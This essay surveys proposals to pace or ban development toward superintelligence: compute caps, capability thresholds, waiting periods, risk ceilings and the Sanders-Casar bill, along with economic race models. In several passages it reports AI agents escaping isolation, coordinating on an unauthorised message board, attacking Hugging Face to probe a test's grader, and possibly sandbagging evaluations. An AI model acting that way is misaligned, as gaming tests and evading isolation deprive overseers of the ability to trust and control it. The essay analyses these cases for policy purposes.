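# Can regulation stop a race to superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it?

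## What the race is and what regulation would have to do

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, but a handful of companies are training models that come closer each year. None of them has a control solution, meaning a method, backed by adequate evidence, for keeping a superintelligent system within the limits people set for it. For years, only a small circle of researchers discussed whether binding rules could slow or stop the companies until somebody finds such a method. Then, in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of those companies, asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation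 of AI.

That loop is recursive self-improvement: people use AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Writers disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the term applies. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that designs and builds its successor with no human help. In that sense, recursive self-improvement has not begun. Amodei said on 30 November that models cannot yet do this but could "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In the looser sense, it is a matter of degree, and AI systems are doing a growing share of the work.

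The race is among frontier developers, the companies able to train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google and Meta, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI competes with them. Chinese developers trail the American ones. It is hard to tell how close the American companies are to each other, partly because they release models so often. Anthropic published Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and by late November OpenAI had put out two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google had Gemini Neon, according to *AI #196* in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Rankings based on public models are also out of date, because the companies' best models are not public. Anthropic alone had three internal models stronger than anything the public had seen, according to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

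A race, in the sense that matters for regulation, is competition in which each developer or state goes faster, or takes less care, than it would if its rivals also held back. For example, a company is racing if it cuts a month of safety testing because it expects a rival to launch first, but not if it hurries because customers want a better product.

Governments can race too. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches competent people at most mental tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see three dangers in that approach. A rival may pull ahead, and fear of that may start a war. Both dangers are familiar from older arms races. The third, which is new, is that the winner may build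 something it cannot control, in which case it hardly matters who won. The three authors also say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, an American push could help draw China into the race.

### Why control counts as unsolved

Developers cannot yet show that they control their existing agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside those companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

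A few months later, a similar incident spread beyond the company running the agents. OpenAI was testing how well agents could break into computer systems. Between 11 and 13 July, someone attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI worked out that a swarm of its own agents had probably done it and moved to contain them, according to its August technical report. METR investigated separately and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. In METR's best reading, the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, and much less to steal the answers.

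Based on this accident, Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could take over "the entire internet" with a network of hijacked machines within 6 to 12 months. He published no calculation to support this, and his company competes with the one that had the accident. He also conceded that nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic.

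Most of the evidence that a model is safe comes from tests, and in this case the agents targeted the test itself. If a model may behave well because it has worked out how the grader works, a good grade is weak evidence of what it will do when nobody is grading. A superintelligent system would presumably be better at this than its examiners. A control solution therefore needs some basis for confidence besides good test results, and nobody has produced one that outside experts accept.

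### How far AI already speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, where four METR researchers spent 11 weeks from mid-August to late October 2026. They saw internal figures on how the company trains its models and test scores for unreleased models, and conducted about 15 staff interviews. Their main finding, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

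The calculation behind the headline uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. Across Anthropic's models, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's best guess was that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from AI, mostly from AI that assists researchers rather than AI that works alone.

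Much larger figures also circulate, but they measure other things. Anthropic's staff told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because it came from quick polls on an office chat system, and because speeding up employees does not speed up the company by the same amount. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues reject, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's output has more than doubled but risen far less than eightfold.

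Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how a modest figure for the company and an enormous one for the individual could both be right. (She works at METR but took no part in the study.) Treat a model's capability as the product of two things, computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms, so that their growth rates add:

growth in capability = growth in algorithms + growth in computing power

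Suppose growth in computing power and growth in algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, say 1 each, for a total of 2. To double the total to 4 while computing power still grows at 1, algorithms must grow at 3, three times their old rate. Cotra's range is two to three times. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and the computing power for experiments is fixed, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra arrives at perhaps ten times today's labour, though she stresses that this is very uncertain. The equal weights are assumed for convenience, and nobody has measured them.

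Anthropic's public account, meanwhile, was less dramatic and seems to conflict with this one. The company's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI makes overall progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", according to Markus Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document a developer publishes alongside a model) put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR later estimated that the speedup was roughly twofold.

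METR and Anthropic measure nearly, but not exactly, the same thing. A later system card, for the smaller Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7, and METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because METR added new models that Anthropic had not released. METR's figure also covers acceleration from any cause, whereas Anthropic's threshold covers only acceleration plausibly attributable to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7. The baselines also differ, and METR's covers "well-specified tasks" while Anthropic's policy refers to overall progress. The remaining dispute is whether an uncertain number is above or below the threshold. According to Brinsa, the private version of Anthropic's August report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true value was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*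 (2026) accepts that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish, responding for the company, as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That may well be true, but the public has to rely on METR's word, and METR depends on Anthropic for access.

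There are better reasons for doubt than the redactions. METR warned that its index rests on tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate the models' abilities, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used as a baseline. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to a different cause, reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, where AI manages much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI finishes 80% of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October than the well-known forecasts implied. Naam had little Anthropic data, so he and METR could both be right about different companies and different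 kinds of task.

How soon this leads to superintelligence is therefore very uncertain, and a legislature has to plan for the whole range of estimates. Cotra's naive extrapolation gives about a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even the people who most fear such outcomes commonly think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

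### From a pause to pacing

The best-known early call to slow down was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They did not, and Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense then, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By July 2026 the language had changed to "pacing", which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models advance, without necessarily stopping. A letter that month was titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei took up the phrase in September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported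 his call, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it.

### Four tests for a rule

To hold the race back until someone knows how to control superintelligence, a government would need a rule that passes each of four tests.

To stop the race, regulation would have to bind every developer able to take part in it. A limit on one company mostly changes who is in front. A careful company hurries because it believes somebody else will not wait, and only a rule that binds every competitor at once removes the grounds for that belief. Companies may not be able to write such a rule by themselves, because, as Amodei notes, some useful forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and need government support. Even a perfect American law would not bind developers in other countries.

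A rule that only requires reports does not limit the speed of AI development or the capability of models. METR's study is close to the best that disclosure has achieved anywhere, and a duty to publish such studies would not by itself slow a single training run. Anthropic's threshold does not slow development either. Rodriguez explains that by the time the company reaches it, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be watching its own AI development more closely. Defenders of reporting rules fairly reply that a quantity must be measured before anyone can cap it. Publicity may also shame a company into restraint. Within four weeks of METR's report, Anthropic had announced a short waiting period before new models may help to improve later ones. But a company can drop a measure that it adopted voluntarily.

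A breach might not be noticed in time. OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents as the attackers, even though it was not trying to hide anything. A developer that wanted to hide a breach could keep its best model unreleased and say nothing. Rendall and colleagues also note that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Faster progress makes the problem worse, because when the pace doubles, three months of undetected cheating achieves what six months did before. Yet Mother Jones points out that access for inspectors such as METR still depends largely on company policy. McCandlish's worry about a roadmap for rivals is a good reason to keep inspectors' findings confidential, but not to deny them access.

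The rule would have to last until someone finds a way to control superintelligence. The pause that the 2023 letter asked for could have ended after six months with the problem still unsolved. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, but reducing the risk is not the same as solving the problem, and nobody knows how long a solution will take. A rule with a fixed end date could therefore lapse too early. If the rule instead lasts until a solution is found, some official has to decide when that has happened, while companies with fortunes at stake press for an early approval. Waiting too long would also harm people by delaying cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a rule that outlasted its purpose would put other families in that position.

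## Rules proposed for national law

Nearly all the detailed proposals are for American law because most frontier developers are American companies. None of the rules below would bind a developer in China. The rules differ in how much they would slow development, how easily a developer could break them unnoticed, and whether they would last until someone knows how to control superintelligence.

The fullest plan from inside the industry is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. It sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most capable models. An embedded evaluator is an outside inspector with employee-like access inside a developer. According to the Spanish-language news site Diario TI, developers would have to assess each new frontier model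 when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it. Amodei has an obvious interest in such a law, because it would bind Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic, which already pays for some of the precautions it would require.

The main plan from outside the industry came four months earlier. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made four proposals on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. They sell no models, but their reputation rests partly on having predicted fast and dangerous progress. They say they spent "the better part of a week" on the proposals and call them tentative.

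Lifland and colleagues think the government could impose a simple version of their plan immediately. One reader disagreed in a comment on the AI Futures Project's site, arguing that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps, and that the Supreme Court has recently read the president's emergency economic powers narrowly. If the reader is right, all of these rules need a new act of Congress.

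### Limits on computing power

A compute cap limits the computing power that developers may use for training or capability research. The bluntest version is a pause on training, which Lifland and colleagues propose as a stopgap. The government would order developers to use all their computing power for inference, meaning running finished models for outside customers, until it has a more precise rule ready.

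The proposal's finer rule sets minimum shares for how a developer uses its computing power. In its example, at least 70% serves outside customers and at least 25% goes to safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. An auditor would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since one experiment can serve both. The auditor would therefore check only that the developer publishes the code and outputs from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A developer that secretly used that share to build a better model would be showing its competitors how to build it too. The government would measure how fast capabilities were still rising and adjust the shares accordingly.

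The weakness of the 5% cap is that a developer can double its allowance by doubling its stock of chips. Algorithms also keep improving under a cap, though more slowly, because researchers need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumes, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. A developer that loses nine-tenths of its experimental computing power would then keep about a third of its former pace (√0.1 ≈ 0.32), but it would regain its full pace if AI multiplied its research labour by ten (√(10 × 0.1) = 1). Somebody would therefore have to keep tightening the cap as AI takes over more of the research, and the law would have to allow this without a new vote each time.

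Two bills in Congress use computing power in other ways. A draft from Senator Bernie Sanders would prohibit the construction of new AI data centres, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). That would limit the total supply of computing power, but a developer could still move its existing chips from customers to training. S. 2938, a Senate bill, uses computing power only to determine which systems it covers. These are systems that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation. A fixed number goes out of date when developers find ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing power, so the bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose another definition, which Congress must approve.

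Computing power is still probably the easiest of these things to audit, because chips are physical objects and data centres keep records of what they run. I expect cheating on a compute cap to be harder to hide, at least inside one country, than cheating on a rule about how capable a model is.

### Capability thresholds and licences to train

In September, Amodei suggested limiting the computing power used for capability research. He now prefers capability thresholds, meaning measured levels of ability, set by a qualified agency, at which a rule begins to apply. If a model reached a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security, the agency could block its training or deployment until the developer made them. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei prefers thresholds because they reward a developer for making its models safer, whereas a compute cap only slows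 the developer down. Parekh, who writes for investors, adds that a compute cap would directly reduce demand for chips, unlike thresholds.

Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a similar idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first, they would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

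OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Take a passage of N words (in practice, word fragments) and let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the i-th word after reading the words before it. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives each one a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Regulators could compare companies' models this way if all the companies used the same text and counted words the same way. But further training can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a law that relied on perplexity alone could miss the abilities that matter most.

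OpenAI's essay proposes no enforcement agency, penalty or waiting period, and it leaves open who decides whether a safeguard is sufficient. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific. It proposed an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits, and suggested that developers might agree to limit how much capability grows each year. OpenAI now complains that it paused training in September "at a real competitive cost". A shared standard would hold its rivals back too, but only if somebody could make them comply.

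Amodei wants government agencies, or testers they license, to examine frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could then block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Parekh reads this power, combined with the thresholds, as close to requiring a licence to train, and considers it the most far-reaching idea in Amodei's essay. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. Their bill would require developers to submit plans to a new federal department before development and get its final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

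Whether the regulator can veto a training run or must approve it in advance matters a lot. If the agency has too few staff to examine a run in time, the run goes ahead under a veto but waits under a permission rule. New agencies are usually short of staff, so a veto that seems strict could stop very little, while a permission rule could delay harmless projects for months.

Either way, the regulator has to judge a model before it exists or catch it partway through training, which requires people inside the company. Another reader on the AI Futures Project's site pointed out that Anthropic could narrow METR's access as soon as an audit threatened to constrain training. Amodei's law would take away that choice by following the example of bank supervision, where examiners work on site. thezvi supports the idea but doubts that testing and auditing will have "teeth", since the major developers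 already test their models and let outsiders do so.

### A ceiling on risk

Computing power and capability are stand-ins for danger, and Lifland and colleagues would ideally regulate the danger itself. A developer would make a safety case, which is a documented argument, open to outside review, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Independent assessors would estimate the risk, and the government would set a ceiling on the risk a company may create, for example less than 1% existential risk per month. A company above the ceiling would have to slow down or change its methods.

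This gives developers a reason to cooperate on safety. For instance, they might all agree to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, because the switch would lower everyone's measured risk. The ceiling also stops constraining developers when it is no longer needed, because the assessors' risk estimates fall once someone finds a control solution.

A monthly ceiling limits the hazard, which is the chance of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet, but the total risk still builds up. At 1% a month, the total risk after n months is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 11% after one year and 40% after 51 months. Suppose, for illustration, that an unrestricted race would have a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the ceiling held for 51 months and a control solution then arrived, the chance would fall to about 40%. If the solution took eleven and a half years, the chance would again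 be 75%, even if everyone had followed the rule.

If the 1% limit applies to each company separately and five companies run independent risks at that limit, the combined risk is nearly 5% a month, or about 45% over a year. A law would need to set one limit for the whole industry and divide it among the companies, which would fight over their shares.

Nobody can measure existential risk to the nearest percentage point, and Lifland and colleagues concede that the assessments would be subjective. A malicious or incompetent government could therefore abuse this rule more easily than a compute cap. Some of the vocabulary has nevertheless reached Congress. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" and "independent verification organization" among the terms the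 draft would define.

### A waiting period before a model helps to build the next

Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period during which developers may not use a new model to improve the capabilities of later ones, but may use it for safety work. The wait starts when a developer has a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could increase that substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

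Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which left Olle Häggström nearly speechless in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If it takes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and no progress happens during each wait, the waits delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström regards both assumptions as generous, and says six generations may be a gross overestimate.

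On the same assumptions, the legal version would buy 360 to 540 days. That is roughly the extra year or so that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. But the assumption of no progress is unrealistic, since researchers would carry on with the previous model. Say a generation takes G days with the newest model's help, and the older model gives a fraction s of that speed. During a wait of W days the researchers complete sW days' worth of work, so (as long as they do not finish the whole generation in that time) the generation takes

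G + W(1 − s) days

and the real delay is W(1 − s). If the older model is three-quarters as useful as the new one, a wait of 60 to 90 days costs only 15 to 22.5 days. Over six generations that is 90 to 135 days, and Anthropic's 14-day version shrinks from 84 days to 21. The delay shrinks further if the developer would have spent part of the wait on safety tests or other work that did not need the new model.

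The formula also shows that the rule slows progress only slightly while AI is a modest help, but much more once AI does most of the work, when the danger of a runaway loop is greatest. This is the best argument for the rule. If each new model is ten times as useful as the last, s is 0.1 and the wait delays progress by nearly its full length. The rule also sets a minimum time for each turn of the loop, because no model can contribute to its successor until the wait is over, but it does not limit how much better each successor may be.

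Amodei's defenders can reply to Häggström that the 14 days are an experiment, and that an agency could extend the legal wait well beyond 90 days. Both points are true, but the second helps only if the agency has the evidence and independence to do so. Häggström's deeper complaint is that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless his competitors do. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. A law would make this disagreement less important because it would bind the competitors too.

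Lifland and colleagues propose a stricter rule: developers may use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow the loop and also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to the next model. A reader on their site raised two objections, which also apply to Amodei's rule. Capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models were aligned, and it is hard to say when training has ended, because developers often keep training a model after its first version works. A company could also release many small improvements, none of them "significant" enough to start the waiting period.

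Breaches would also be hard to spot because Anthropic's staff already use Claude for most of their programming, so an inspector would have to work out from the records whether a new model was helping with safety research or capability research. In The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna calls for a simpler rule, a ban on self-improving AI with civil and criminal liability. But as Amodei notes, companies have used AI for years to write data filters and speed up chip operations, and a ban would also have to specify which of those uses count as self-improvement.

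### Outright prohibition

The best-known call for prohibition is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably. Of all these proposals, this one most directly addresses the need for a way to control superintelligence. But the short declaration leaves open who would certify the consensus and how many dissenters would prevent it.

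Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now and not wait for another warning shot. This is reasonable if an early mistake could be impossible to recover from. It is less persuasive to anyone who expects danger to grow slowly, with plenty of smaller accidents to learn from.

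*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, would first pause all development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Work on permitted systems could then resume, but superintelligence would stay illegal. The agency would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence that a company built despite the ban. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution.

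The bill's definition of superintelligence has already changed once. In the summary of 3 September, it meant AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. By 23 September, the AI had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor might have had a case against models already on sale. Both versions also cover any AI able to disempower humanity, regardless of how well it performs other tasks.

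No one can be sure before training whether a model will be superintelligent, and afterwards it may be too late. So the bill also bans "precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as a model's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. This is sensible in principle, but the list may cover many models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that industry employees warn the newest models are learning to "trick" their overseers. If they are right, the ban on deception would apply to models that exist today. Casar nonetheless says the bill would not pause all AI, and he looks forward to medical breakthroughs.

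Sanders and Casar are politicians who presented the bill shortly before an election, but some of their supporters have reasons to keep quiet. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who presumably gain nothing financially from stopping their employers. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach".

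Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. thezvi complains that Amodei never explains why he believes it can be built safely, and asks whether he would want a pause that included everyone. His answer would show whether he disagrees with the prohibitionists mostly about diplomacy or about how dangerous the technology is.

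The bill's weakest point is that its ban would be permanent, whereas Hinton and Bengio's would lift when its two conditions were met. If someone found a way to control superintelligence, Congress would have to repeal the law before anyone could use that method.

### Whether incumbents would write the rules

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei's plan invites regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials who are supposed to regulate it. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but ignores the regulators, who would have the power to shut it down. Because the rules would cover only companies that can afford large legal teams, he argues, those companies would end up writing the rules and shutting out everyone else, which would hurt small companies like the one he runs.

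The usual reply, exempting small companies, would help start-ups but not a challenger that grows large enough to compete at the frontier. An earlier Anthropic proposal covered only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A video start-up would fall far below these thresholds. Some rules would also favour the leaders by design. Under minimum compute shares, for example, 5% of the biggest company's chips would support far more research than 5% of a newcomer's.

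Amodei's plan includes some checks on the regulator. He wants it to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. Federal law would set a minimum, so states could set stricter rules if the federal government became too friendly with the companies. Obeying the rules would not protect a company from lawsuits. It is less clear whether Anthropic will fight for all this. Diario TI reports that a draft bill from the company, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws. It also quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who says Anthropic is lobbying for minimal oversight.

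Bullock's criticism points to a different kind of capture from the one Le Pogam fears. Incumbents might use their influence to keep the rules weak, and the race would continue. For stopping a race, that is worse than a cartel of three careful companies, which would be bad for customers but easier to slow down than many competing companies.

### Whether an agency can measure the thresholds

A capability threshold is useless if no one can tell when a model has crossed it. Amodei's essay gives no threshold values. Even after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR could only estimate that the company's speedup was between 1.3 and 3 times, a range that includes Anthropic's threshold of 2. A new agency with less access would be unlikely to do better. A model that games its tests, as OpenAI's agents tried to in July, could also score low on purpose.

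Supporters of pacing mostly accept this. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, according to the think tank IFP, signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which asked the government to help build the tools for pacing. Lifland and colleagues suggest that regulators start with a public measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and add private tests that developers cannot train for. OpenAI has begun to publish its perplexity figures, and Amodei has welcomed them as a step towards a common measure.

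Lawmakers can regulate before the measurements are good by starting with rules that need little measuring. A pause or a minimum share of computing power requires an auditor to count chips and hours. Lifland and colleagues recommend starting with such rules and moving on to risk ceilings when the assessors are ready. Congress could also decide now who has the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the limit is 2 and a model's estimated range is 1.3 to 3. The developer has to stop if it must prove that the model is below the limit, but can carry on if the agency must prove that the model is above it.

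## Economic models of competing companies

All these rules depend on a guess that a company would be willing to slow down if its rivals had to as well. Economists have built models of this guess, several of them in 2026. A model can show which conditions make companies race and whether a rule would change those conditions. It cannot show how likely a catastrophe is, because the modeller has to supply that probability, or something equivalent, at the start.

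### More rivals and bigger prizes

The usual starting point is *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model: each firm has some level of capability and gives up part of its speed to be safer. The firm with the highest capability after that sacrifice wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of a disaster that destroys the technology's entire value. A firm can improve its odds of winning by cutting safety a little, which encourages its competitors to do the same. A bigger prize makes cutting safety more tempting, and extra rivals can too, because a careful firm then has more competitors that might beat it.

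*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. If more companies share the same total budget, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Companies can expect to gain from reaching AGI if the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though they can expect to lose. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a company that stays out still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes one, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

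The critical size matters for compute caps because more resources per company make AGI safer in markets below that size and less safe in markets above it. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but with few competitors, a richer company can spend more on safety as well as speed. A cap on total computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a small market, unless it also protected the safety budget, as Lifland and colleagues' minimum shares would. Nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether today's handful of frontier developers is above or below the critical size.

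Consolidation can also help in this model, so even if rules shut out newcomers, as Le Pogam fears, they might still make the race safer. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a company may want industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because they relieve the pressure to match its rivals. Amodei's essays could therefore be both sincere and self-serving.

### When companies would slow down by themselves

In both of those models, each company chooses once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any moment. It examines when companies that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

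Each company picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, advances at a steady speed g, which is less than 1, so companies at full speed outrun it. Disaster is possible only while the more capable company is above the threshold. The hazard rate may rise with the distance above it, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. During a pause, models above the threshold stay dangerous until it catches up with them.

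Until then, a company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If both companies' capabilities increase equally, each company's profit grows at the rate α − β.

The simplest case has a constant hazard λ above the threshold. Suppose that both companies start exactly on the threshold and discount future profits at a rate r. Measured in multiples of present profit, the two futures are worth

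both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing means slower growth and no danger. Racing means faster growth, but the hazard eats into the expected profits like an extra discount rate. Pacing pays each company at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, the hazard has to be at least 0.02 for pacing to be worth as much as racing. That is 2% a year if the model's unit of time is a year. With a discount rate of 10%, pacing is worth 12.5 years of present profit. Racing is worth 14.3 years at a hazard of 1%, and 11.1 years at 3%.

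That calculation compares two futures in which the companies do the same thing. It does not settle whether either of them would keep pacing when it is free to speed up, or would slow down while its rival races. For that, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour from which neither company gains by departing alone. They find two cutoffs, which divide the possible hazards into three regions. Take α = 0.10 and β = 0.06, which keeps the difference at 0.04:

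- Below (1 − g)(α − β), here 2%, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from the threshold is not.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, here 5%, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above 5%, the pacing strategy is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless of what happens is not.

The lower cutoff equals the payoff condition. A company that races alone from the threshold faces the same hazard as in a joint race and earns at least as much, since its rival cannot get ahead of it. So if joint racing beats pacing, each company would leave the pacing agreement. The upper cutoff contains only α because it concerns a company whose rival never slows down. If that company holds back, it gives up growth from its own capability without slowing its rival, so the hazard has to be higher before holding back is worthwhile.

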